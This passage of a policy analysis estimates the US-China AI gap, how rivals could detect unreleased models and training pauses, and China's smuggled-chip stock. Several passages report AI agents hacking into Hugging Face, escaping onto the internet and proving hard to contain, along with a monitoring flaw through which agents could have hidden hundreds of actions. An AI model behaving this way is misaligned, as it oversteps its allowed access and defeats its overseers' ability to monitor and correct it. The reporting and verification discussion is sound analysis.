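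Moonshot's own results were also impressive. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that the company published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (carrying out tasks with software tools), and that none tested cyber capability, biology or chemistry. The same analyst then estimated K3's lag in several ways:

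| Method | Months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, compared with the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, distance between trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch index, compared with the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch index, distance between trend lines | 6.1 |
| Epoch index, time for the Chinese trend to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 11 (range 8.7 to 14.4) |

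Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, bases 58% of its index on agentic work and short coding problems. The analyst considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but not to general capability. The Epoch figures are provisional because the analyst calculated K3's score from the few results available at the time. Even so, the analyst's figures for K3 ranged from about 1 to 6 months depending only on the index and the method of comparison.

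The last row estimates when Chinese models will reach the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, while the other rows estimate when American models reached K3's level. The forward estimate is longer because the Chinese trend line on this index is less steep than the American one. It is closer to the catch-up time that a paused leader needs to know, but it depends on the Chinese trend continuing. With the 6-month response time used earlier, the margin would be about minus 1 month using a backward-looking lag of 5 months, and plus 5 months using the forward estimate.

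A week after the release, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their main benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into as powerful an attack as it can. K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

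In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The two best American models in earlier testing had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

That is strong evidence against the claim that K3 had caught up in offensive cyber work, but weak evidence about the size of the overall lead. The assessment did not cover mathematics, general programming or research. UK AISI and CAISI called it preliminary, and the way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run. K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, so it had a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

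The size of the gap also depended on which American models K3 was compared with. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8, both much closer to K3's 32% than to the leaders' 76%. (The set-ups may have differed, as GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the first publication and 24% in the second.) K3 was therefore very far behind the best American models at attacking software, but not so far behind the best models on general sale in the spring. Just after the frontier jumps, a rival can be far behind in ability even if it is only a few months behind in time.

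By the end of July, the usual estimate had returned to roughly its level before the release. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations interpreted the joint test as showing K3 about six months behind in cyber, and he estimated that China was 6 to 8 months behind overall. The second figure is an expert's judgment from an interview, not a new measurement, but it is closer to the estimates based on the Epoch index than to the headlines. An American government that had set its policy on 17 July, using the rankings then available, might have concluded that it had no lead left to give up by pausing.

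### Tuning, elicitation and distillation

Developers can tune a model to widely watched benchmarks, which raises its scores by more than its ability and makes the rival look closer than it is. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for public ones, and warns that its estimate of a 4-month lag may be too short for this reason. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below the 60% of the older Opus 4.6.

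Weak elicitation has the opposite effect, making a rival's model look less capable than it is. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers usually know a rival's model less well than its developer does. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% without a special prompt written by Z.ai. That drop is larger than the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on any of the three mathematics tests. AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort to get the best out of open-weight models and probably underestimates them slightly. V4 Pro also refused some of AISI's tasks at first, mostly ones that involved working out how a program functions. AISI asked again, but a tester who didn't would have recorded the refusals as failures.

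Safety filters make this problem worse for anyone testing American models from outside. For ExploitBench, CAISI and AISI used versions of the closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. A Chinese agency buying access to the same models would be subject to the filters and might conclude that the models were worse at hacking than they are. It could not download the models and remove the filters, as American testers can with most Chinese models. Beijing may therefore underestimate American cyber capability even for models on public sale. Stronger models that American companies have not released would add to the error.

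Distillation raises a harder question because the capability it gives is real. McGuire describes companies sending an American model hundreds of thousands or millions of queries and training their own model on the answers, which spares them part of the most expensive work. All three leading American developers and the White House have accused Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale. The White House also alleges that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude when asked, and its style resembles Fable 5's. Both are signs of distillation, but they don't show how much of K3's ability came from it.

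Chinese documents also provide evidence of the practice. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated methods of training Chinese models on the output of American ones.

Distillation can distort a lag estimate because the copied model may be strong mainly in the areas the copier asked about. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why K3 did so well on general benchmarks and so badly on cyber exploits. The copier possibly couldn't collect much hacking help because American companies' filters block it. If so, a general index overstates the follower's hacking ability, which is the capability that worries governments most.

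A rival that depends on copying the leader would slow down if the leader paused, as the AI Futures Project assumed when it estimated that China would take about a year to catch up. Benchmarks also cannot distinguish such a rival from one that could make the same progress alone at its old pace.

The analyst scaling01 used rates of progress to estimate how much Chinese developers were copying, and found that they had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having less computing power. Distillation would explain this, but so would tuning to the index, or the fact that following is easier than leading. Since all three would produce the same curve, scaling01 is right not to consider the estimate particularly good.

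### Estimates from October to December 2026

The newest estimates rely more on judgment than on new testing. In October Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, put the American lead at "somewhere in the order of six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition, agreed that American models were ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

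The same week, China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University as saying that DeepSeek's breakthrough had cut the gap from two or three years to two or three months. His earlier figure of two or three years looks too high, because Epoch AI's record since 2023 contains no gap longer than 14 months. If he was measuring something broader than benchmark scores, his estimates may not be comparable with the other figures.

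The expected direction changed in late November, after OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation and Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reported delays to flagship models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but it expected that interval to reach 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

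Longer intervals between releases would raise the measured lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier on arrival as the last. If every major Chinese model arrived 5 months behind, the lag would climb to 11 months before the next release if releases came every 6 months, and to 17 months if they came once a year. In practice, several Chinese companies release models at different times, which keeps the peaks lower.

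In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that anyone planning a slowdown should instead ask, "What would the US-China gap look like if we slowed down?" They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. They single out distillation because its influence may be large and American companies could do something about it.

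The November restrictions offer a rough test of that division. On its usual schedule, Moonshot would release K3's successor in about January 2027. If the new model arrives on time and no further behind than K3 was, Chinese developers depend less on American output than many in Washington assume, and a paused leader would have less time than the AI Futures Project estimates. If it arrives late or performs poorly, they probably depend on the United States a good deal. But the chip restrictions and the distillation defences took effect around the same time, so a delay would not show which caused it.

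## Judging unreleased models and whether training has stopped

A released model sets a lower bound on its developer's capability, because the developer may already be using something stronger in-house. If Moonshot has released no successor to K3 by the spring of 2027, for example, outsiders can't conclude that it hasn't built one. During a pause, a rival needs to know about any stronger unreleased model and any training that might improve it further.

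### How hidden models change the lag

Suppose an American developer waits u months between reaching a level of capability and releasing a model at that level, and a Chinese developer waits c months. Tests of released models measure the time between the two releases, which includes both waits. Correcting for them gives

true lag = released lag + u − c

With a released lag of 6 months, u = 4 and c = 1 give a true lag of 9 months. If c is 5 instead, the true lag is 5 months. The gap between the released lag and the true lag depends only on the difference between the two waits, so tests of released models give the true lag if both sides hold their models back equally long.

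Counting only one side's hidden models can cause a large error. An American executive might compare their company's unreleased model with the best Chinese model on sale. In the second example, that comparison gives a lag of 6 + 4 = 10 months, twice the true one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November passage in which Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His upper figure of 12 months is higher than the 9 months at the top of the range from tests. He may have been counting models that only Anthropic can see, although he doesn't say so.

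In the same passage he wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a few months of unreleased progress could reverse the public ranking of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's duty to delay depends on clear evidence about competitors, and OpenAI's public products therefore cannot provide it.

### Clues to what a developer has not released

The simplest way to estimate a rival's unreleased capability is to look at how long earlier models waited for release. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months for alignment testing, according to *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* (mtslive). The finished version of its Astra model probably waited less than a month. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI was slowing Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as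 GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days later.

At the recent American pace of a little over 50 points a month on CAISI's scale, an unreleased model would be about 50 points ahead of the public one with a one-month wait and about 350 points ahead with a seven-month wait. Its odds of solving a given task would be about 1.3 times the public model's in the first case and about 7 times in the second. Because this range is so wide, an average of past waits is not much help in estimating the gap.

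Companies also reveal a good deal through their own safety notices. In August OpenAI warned that Astra might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. It also attributed the Hugging Face breach to a different unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Readers could conclude that OpenAI had at least two unreleased models, one of them possibly very good at hacking. System cards, in which developers report a model's test results, are less timely because they usually come out with the model. Risk reports can cover models in internal use, but the company decides how much to tell.

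A company's remarks about its own work can also help. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios. This hints at how useful its internal models are, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much correction the code needed or whether a stronger model than the public one wrote it.

Some of the most striking evidence about unreleased models comes from results that no public model has produced. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs. Such results raise the lower bound on a developer's capability, at least in mathematics. They are a poor guide to how far the unreleased model is ahead of public ones, because a modestly better model could produce a major proof if its developer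 used enough computing power. They are also weak evidence of ability in hacking or AI research.

Hiring, purchases and prices are weaker clues. A company that advertises for specialists in very large training runs may be planning one, or may be replacing people who left. A company that stops a run has spare chips, and could sell the capacity to customers or cut its prices. But it might also cut prices because its software has become more efficient or because a competitor has lowered its own. An analyst would need to see several such changes at about the same time, preferably without an ordinary commercial explanation, before concluding much from them.

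### The leaks of November 2026

The best public evidence that the hidden part of AI companies' capability is now large comes from employees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They told Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to release future frontier models at all, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

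Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed the gap in the replies that Mills printed. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The number of sources and the mathematical results also make the central claim credible.

But "far more powerful" could mean two months of progress or ten. The sources were anonymous, and many were worried about safety, which might have affected how they described the models. Their employers also have financial reasons to seem far ahead, and Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public. The article is probably a reason to raise the estimate of u, but it gives no basis for choosing a particular number.

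The debate about internal-only models could matter more in the long run than the present gap. If a company stopped releasing its best models, u would grow by a month every month, and tests of its products would eventually show very little about what its best models can do.

### How each country sees the other

A Chinese analyst who relies on released models will tend to underestimate US capability. This is hard to correct because press leaks support almost any correction, from small to enormous. An estimate at the upper end could provoke the kind of move against Taiwan described in the warning Bauschard cited.

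The Chinese government has not published any estimate of what American companies are holding back. Chinese analysts have reason to suspect that some models are permanently out of their reach. An analysis from Fudan University notes that Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a series of models for American national security agencies, in June 2025, and that Claude became the first frontier model authorised for the US government's classified networks. It describes how Anthropic presents these ties, emphasising limits on military use, as a "carefully constructed protective layer". A reader who shares that view may also have little trust in any pause the company declares.

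For an American analyst, the uncertain quantity is c, the Chinese wait. It was probably short until the summer of 2026, when Z.ai and Moonshot released GLM-5.2 and K3, apparently without much official scrutiny. But Reuters reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. That month *China's Mythos Moment*, by the staff of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, considered what Beijing would do with a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, and four of the staff gave probabilities.

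| Author | Public release with little intervention | Ministries and trusted companies first | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |

They disagree widely about permanent secrecy, but all four think Beijing would more likely than not hold the model back at least for a time. Their last two columns add up to between 55% and 80%. So c might jump just when Chinese models became most dangerous, and American tests of released models would miss the change.

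Irene argues that a model is in many ways easier to hide than the secret factories and mines of Mao's China, since a government could run it among the many commercial systems already in use. Jordan doubts that Xi Jinping would nationalise AI development, because the crackdown on technology companies showed that the state cannot be relied on for breakthroughs. Irene also says that any secret project could be detected through its staff, because China has few leading AI researchers, they know each other, and many have worked abroad. An American analyst could look for well-known researchers who stop publishing or travelling, although some will have joined a company that keeps its research private.

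### OpenAI's two pauses

It is harder to tell whether a developer has stopped training than to judge its hidden models, which are finished and may leak or produce results. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of its most advanced training, and outsiders learned of both pauses from OpenAI.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman then said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, which could have meant one model or all of them. Forkast reported that the pause covered only the model responsible. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the details on 18 August. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning improves a model by trial and error, after it has been pretrained on huge quantities of text. The largest planned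 reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued. OpenAI had not answered questions about when the slowdown began when Reuters published *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Only later reporting placed the two-week pause in late July.

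Without OpenAI's statements, an outsider could have seen little besides the breach, which Forkast dates to reports on 16 July, and could have guessed that it would interrupt some work. The timing of Astra's release was unclear, so nobody could notice a missed date. Even the White House heard about the delay from OpenAI, which had "voluntarily informed the administration", an official told Axios. Astra then came out 16 days after OpenAI said its largest run was on hold. A rival judging by releases would have concluded that OpenAI had not slowed down, which would have been a false alarm under a reciprocal pause.

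In the pause that began in September, the danger was that a rival would miss a violation. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing its most advanced training again, after another agent reached the internet on 20 September. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October. Training was therefore running for the last 22 of the 28 days in which the public believed it had stopped.

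OpenAI had not promised anyone that pause, so the silence broke no agreement. But a rival pausing in return would have stood still for three weeks while OpenAI trained. The Chinese press had no better information than anyone else. *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练* (2026), a report on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网), relied on Bloomberg's account of OpenAI's own post. According to the report, OpenAI also used a great deal of computing power after the July breach to run agents that searched its training systems for flaws. That work can keep chips as busy as training does, so observers of a data centre's power use might not have noticed either pause.

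### Anthropic's summer pause and its pretraining delay

Anthropic also paused training during the summer, and disclosed it only afterwards. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, following two incidents reported in late July. If "several" means at least three, the pause began by about mid-August, so it was probably under way or over when Axios published Anthropic's claim.

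The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was different because the training had not yet begun. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, so outsiders could not have inferred the delay from a breach. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that current products were unaffected.

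There were two possible clues. First, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to other projects, including alignment. Competitors might have heard about this from friends or recruiters, though companies reorganise for many reasons. Second, six days before the essay, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. This was another voluntary disclosure, and it appeared in the middle of an article about something else.

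Even a confirmed pause may also slow a developer by much less than its length suggests. Lifland and his colleagues modelled Anthropic's six-week delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. They think the true figure is slightly higher. A rival that matched the announcement by stopping all research for six weeks would still have given up far more than Anthropic did.

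Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. He estimates that if the company kept this up as AI accelerated AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about 4. But the wait is also harder to check, because neither customers nor satellites can detect whether employees started using a model immediately or two weeks later.

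### Why a gap in releases is weak evidence of a pause

Outsiders can see releases but not training, and a long gap between releases is an unreliable sign of restraint, partly because it appears late. Anthropic's delay concerns a model that will not begin pretraining before January, so any effect on releases will appear months after the delay has ended.

Gaps also have many other causes. Suppose a developer usually releases a model every three months. Say that a gap of more than four months occurs 60% of the time if it has paused for six weeks, and 40% of the time if it has not. (These figures are invented.) An analyst who gave a pause a 20% chance before seeing the gap should now give it

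(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 27%

The gap has raised the probability by only 7 percentage points. The second figure should not be low, as the delays to Chinese flagship models in November 2026 show. Those delays followed American restrictions on chips and distillation, and an American official who took the delays for restraint would have been wrong.

Deliberate violations are harder to detect, because a rival training in secret during an agreed pause has strong reason not to release the result. A lack of releases therefore gives the analyst almost no evidence that training has stopped. A release can still expose a violation if the model is too good to have existed before the pause, but a careful violator would delay releasing it.

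### Evaluators inside the companies

An alternative to guessing is to place evaluators inside AI companies, as Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun voluntary versions, described in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models; others with less access | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
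| Access | Similar to an employee's, for METR | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Publication | METR publishes reports that Anthropic cannot veto; the others have more limited rights | Each group publishes independently |
| Company's control | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information; requests to delay publication |

A person with an employee's access could probably find out within days whether a large training run had stopped, or whether a much stronger model was in use internally. Earlier work at OpenAI suggests that such access can reveal things the company has missed. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system from a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production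 safeguards, but Reuters noted that the two groups had not verified the fixes. A single visit to check on a pause would likewise establish only what was true that day.

The present arrangements are designed to check safety, but a rival would want to know how fast development is going. The size of a training run, its start date and the scores of an unreleased model matter most for a reciprocal pause, but they are also commercial secrets, so a company might well ask to redact them. A delay in publication could be just as damaging. If an evaluator learned on the first day that training had restarted but published a month later, the rival would take a full month longer to detect it.

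A solution for companies might be a short report covering only whether training above an agreed size has stopped and the date of any restart. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle give each company this report on the other. Neither company has announced such an arrangement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

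Beijing has little reason to accept the findings of outside groups as proof, because American companies chose which groups to admit and can redact what they publish. Chinese evaluators with an employee's access to Anthropic might satisfy Beijing, but they would be working close to the model weights that Anthropic delayed its pretraining to protect. Washington restricts even the sale of chips to China, so it would be unlikely to allow this. China would presumably have similar objections to Americans working inside DeepSeek.

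Scher and Thiergart discuss a less intrusive method, in which a country's model runs on protected hardware that executes only code both sides have approved. The other side could then test the model without being able to copy it, and neither side would see the other's sensitive data. Scher and Thiergart think minimal versions may be available soon, but that existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a determined state. Even with perfect hardware, a government could hide its progress by handing over last year's best model and keeping the new one elsewhere, so testers would have to be sure they had received the right model.

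## Counting chips and searching for hidden data centres

A frontier training run needs chips, a building to house them and a lot of electricity. Analysts can therefore estimate an upper limit on what a rival might be training by counting its chips and finding its data centres. Most public work of this kind concerns China. American computing power is easier to count because Nvidia and the big cloud companies publish accounts and local authorities publish permits.

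Analysts convert a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. This leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which also affect how well a group of chips can train a large model, so two stocks with the same number of H100-equivalents may not be equally useful.

### Where China's chips come from

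| Supply | Where the numbers come from | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | Company sales, export licences | Either government can change its policy within months |
| Smuggled chips | Indictments, journalists, dealers | Nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light |
| Domestic production | Sales estimates, supplies of memory and other parts | Output of working chips; hidden stocks of foreign parts |
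| Chips rented or owned abroad | Licences, cloud companies' records | Nobody has a complete list of who uses which chips |

Legal imports are the easiest to estimate for past years. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with American export controls. China bought almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the United States required an export licence in April 2025. The United States lifted that requirement in July, but China then restricted imports.

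Future imports depend mostly on politics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's stronger H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 (its main advantage is memory), so the sale would provide nearly 14 times as much computing power as all the H20 imports. An accurate count of legal imports could therefore be badly out of date a year later.

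Domestic production consists mainly of Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), Huawei produces roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. A major constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

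An analyst could miss a huge memory-smuggling operation and still be right that Huawei was far behind. But the same mistake would make an estimate of how many chips China had far too low, because Huawei's output would be about 11 times the expected figure.

### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies use in other countries.

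Epoch AI made two estimates of the same quantity. The first uses evidence of diversion, meaning chips that left the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and two cases account for almost nine-tenths of them:

- **Supermicro, about 141,000.** American prosecutors accuse employees of this server maker of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth reached China, though it also says that most of the servers went there.
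- **Megaspeed, about 111,000.** This Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own catalogue of its sites found only about 86,000. The other 50,000 are missing, which doesn't prove that they are in China.

Epoch AI reduced these figures to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased the total to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, it used a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew random values for them many times and recorded the range of totals.

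A single pass through the sum, with illustrative values, shows which input matters most. Count three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the rest, which makes about 191,000. Keep 80% of that to allow for inaccurate reporting, which leaves about 153,000. Then divide by the share of smuggling that has come to light:

| Share discovered | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 191,000 |
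| 25% | 612,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's full simulation of diversion gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the discovery rate produces nearly the same interval. Epoch AI's central value for that rate, about 25%, draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where authorities detect roughly a quarter to a third of offences. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling resembles fraud more than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The analogy sounds reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

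The second estimate uses evidence of resale inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise. *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the chips each one sold, then added an allowance for buyers who import their own. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips each, which gives about 118,000 chips. If dealers handle 82% of the trade, the total is about 144,000. For both years together, Epoch AI's simulation of resale gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

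Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to diversion. The combined interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its top is 5.5 times its bottom, compared with about 9 times for diversion alone and 10 times for resale alone. Averaging narrows the range because a high draw from one simulation is often averaged with a low draw from the other. The narrower range is justified if the two estimates have unrelated errors, but if they share an error, the interval should probably be wider.

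Earlier estimates were similar. The Center for a New American Security estimated 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk later put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But Zakaria started from the Center's figure, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from the same work, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent.

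The uncertainty about China's total stock is proportionally smaller. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips gives a total of about 1.5 to 2.8 million. If the 1.2 million is right, the high estimate is less than twice the low one.

The estimate also goes out of date quickly. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock grows about 3.3-fold a year. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025. If smuggling had stopped then, they would be about 1% now.

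### The Senate hearing and the chips in Thailand

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. His admission is credible evidence of smuggling because it hurts Nvidia, which would like fewer restrictions on its sales. But few people doubted that smuggling occurs, and he gave no quantity that would narrow Epoch AI's interval.

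His answer on Megaspeed was more useful for the estimate. Nvidia had found no proof that the company smuggled chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), although some attempts to inspect shipments had failed and the Justice Department was still investigating. If Megaspeed had smuggled none, the central figure in the simple sum above would fall by more than a quarter, from 612,000 to about 435,000.

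Chips that Chinese companies use abroad are another gap in the count. Until November 2026, the rules generally allowed Chinese developers to rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US export-control agency was still mapping this practice in August. Washington therefore probably had no reliable total at the time.

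The best-known case is the White House's allegation about Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had bought servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports the accusation and says that Nvidia's chief disagreed. Kratsios wrote "likely" only about the chips' use, so even he, who may have seen secret intelligence, was apparently surer of where the chips were than of how they were used. He also gave no number, so nobody can add the chips in Thailand to a total.

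Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil have to apply for American export licences under restrictions Washington issued on 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The applications could give American analysts a better record of chips in those countries, but the licence requirement could also push Chinese customers towards suppliers that keep no such record.

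### From chips to training runs

To compare a stock of chips with a limit on training, an analyst has to convert it into operations:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. In practice, chips in a training run lose time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose they achieve 40% of their peak. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. For 100,000 H100s, that gives

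100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

Applying the same calculation to Epoch AI's interval gives a wide range of answers. The last column uses the illustrative limit of 10^27 operations from the earlier discussion of claims about activity.

| Smuggled chips (H100-equivalents) | Operations in 90 days | Days to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | 0.9 × 10^27 | 100 |
| 660,000 (median) | 2.1 × 10^27 | 44 |
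| 1.6 million (high) | 5.0 × 10^27 | 18 |

At the low end, the smuggled chips would need slightly more than three months to break the limit, three months being the average detection time in the earlier worked example. At the high end, they could break it in less than three weeks. The choice of precision adds more uncertainty. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is twice as fast, so a developer that managed to train entirely in 8-bit could need half as long.

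All three rows assume that one organisation has every smuggled chip and uses them all for a single run, which is very unlikely. Dealers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time. One broker arranged a $120 million purchase for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, an order so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI notes that 660,000 H100-equivalents was comparable to what xAI had at the end of 2025, but xAI controlled all its chips.

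Even chips with a single owner may not be used for training, and some may be uninstalled or waiting for power. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its chips unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. A chip count is therefore most useful for ruling out training runs that would need more chips than a country has. If China had only 50,000 H100-equivalents in total, nobody there could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in a few months. China has at least 1.5 million by the estimate above, so the count can't rule out a run of that size.

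### Estimating a data centre from above

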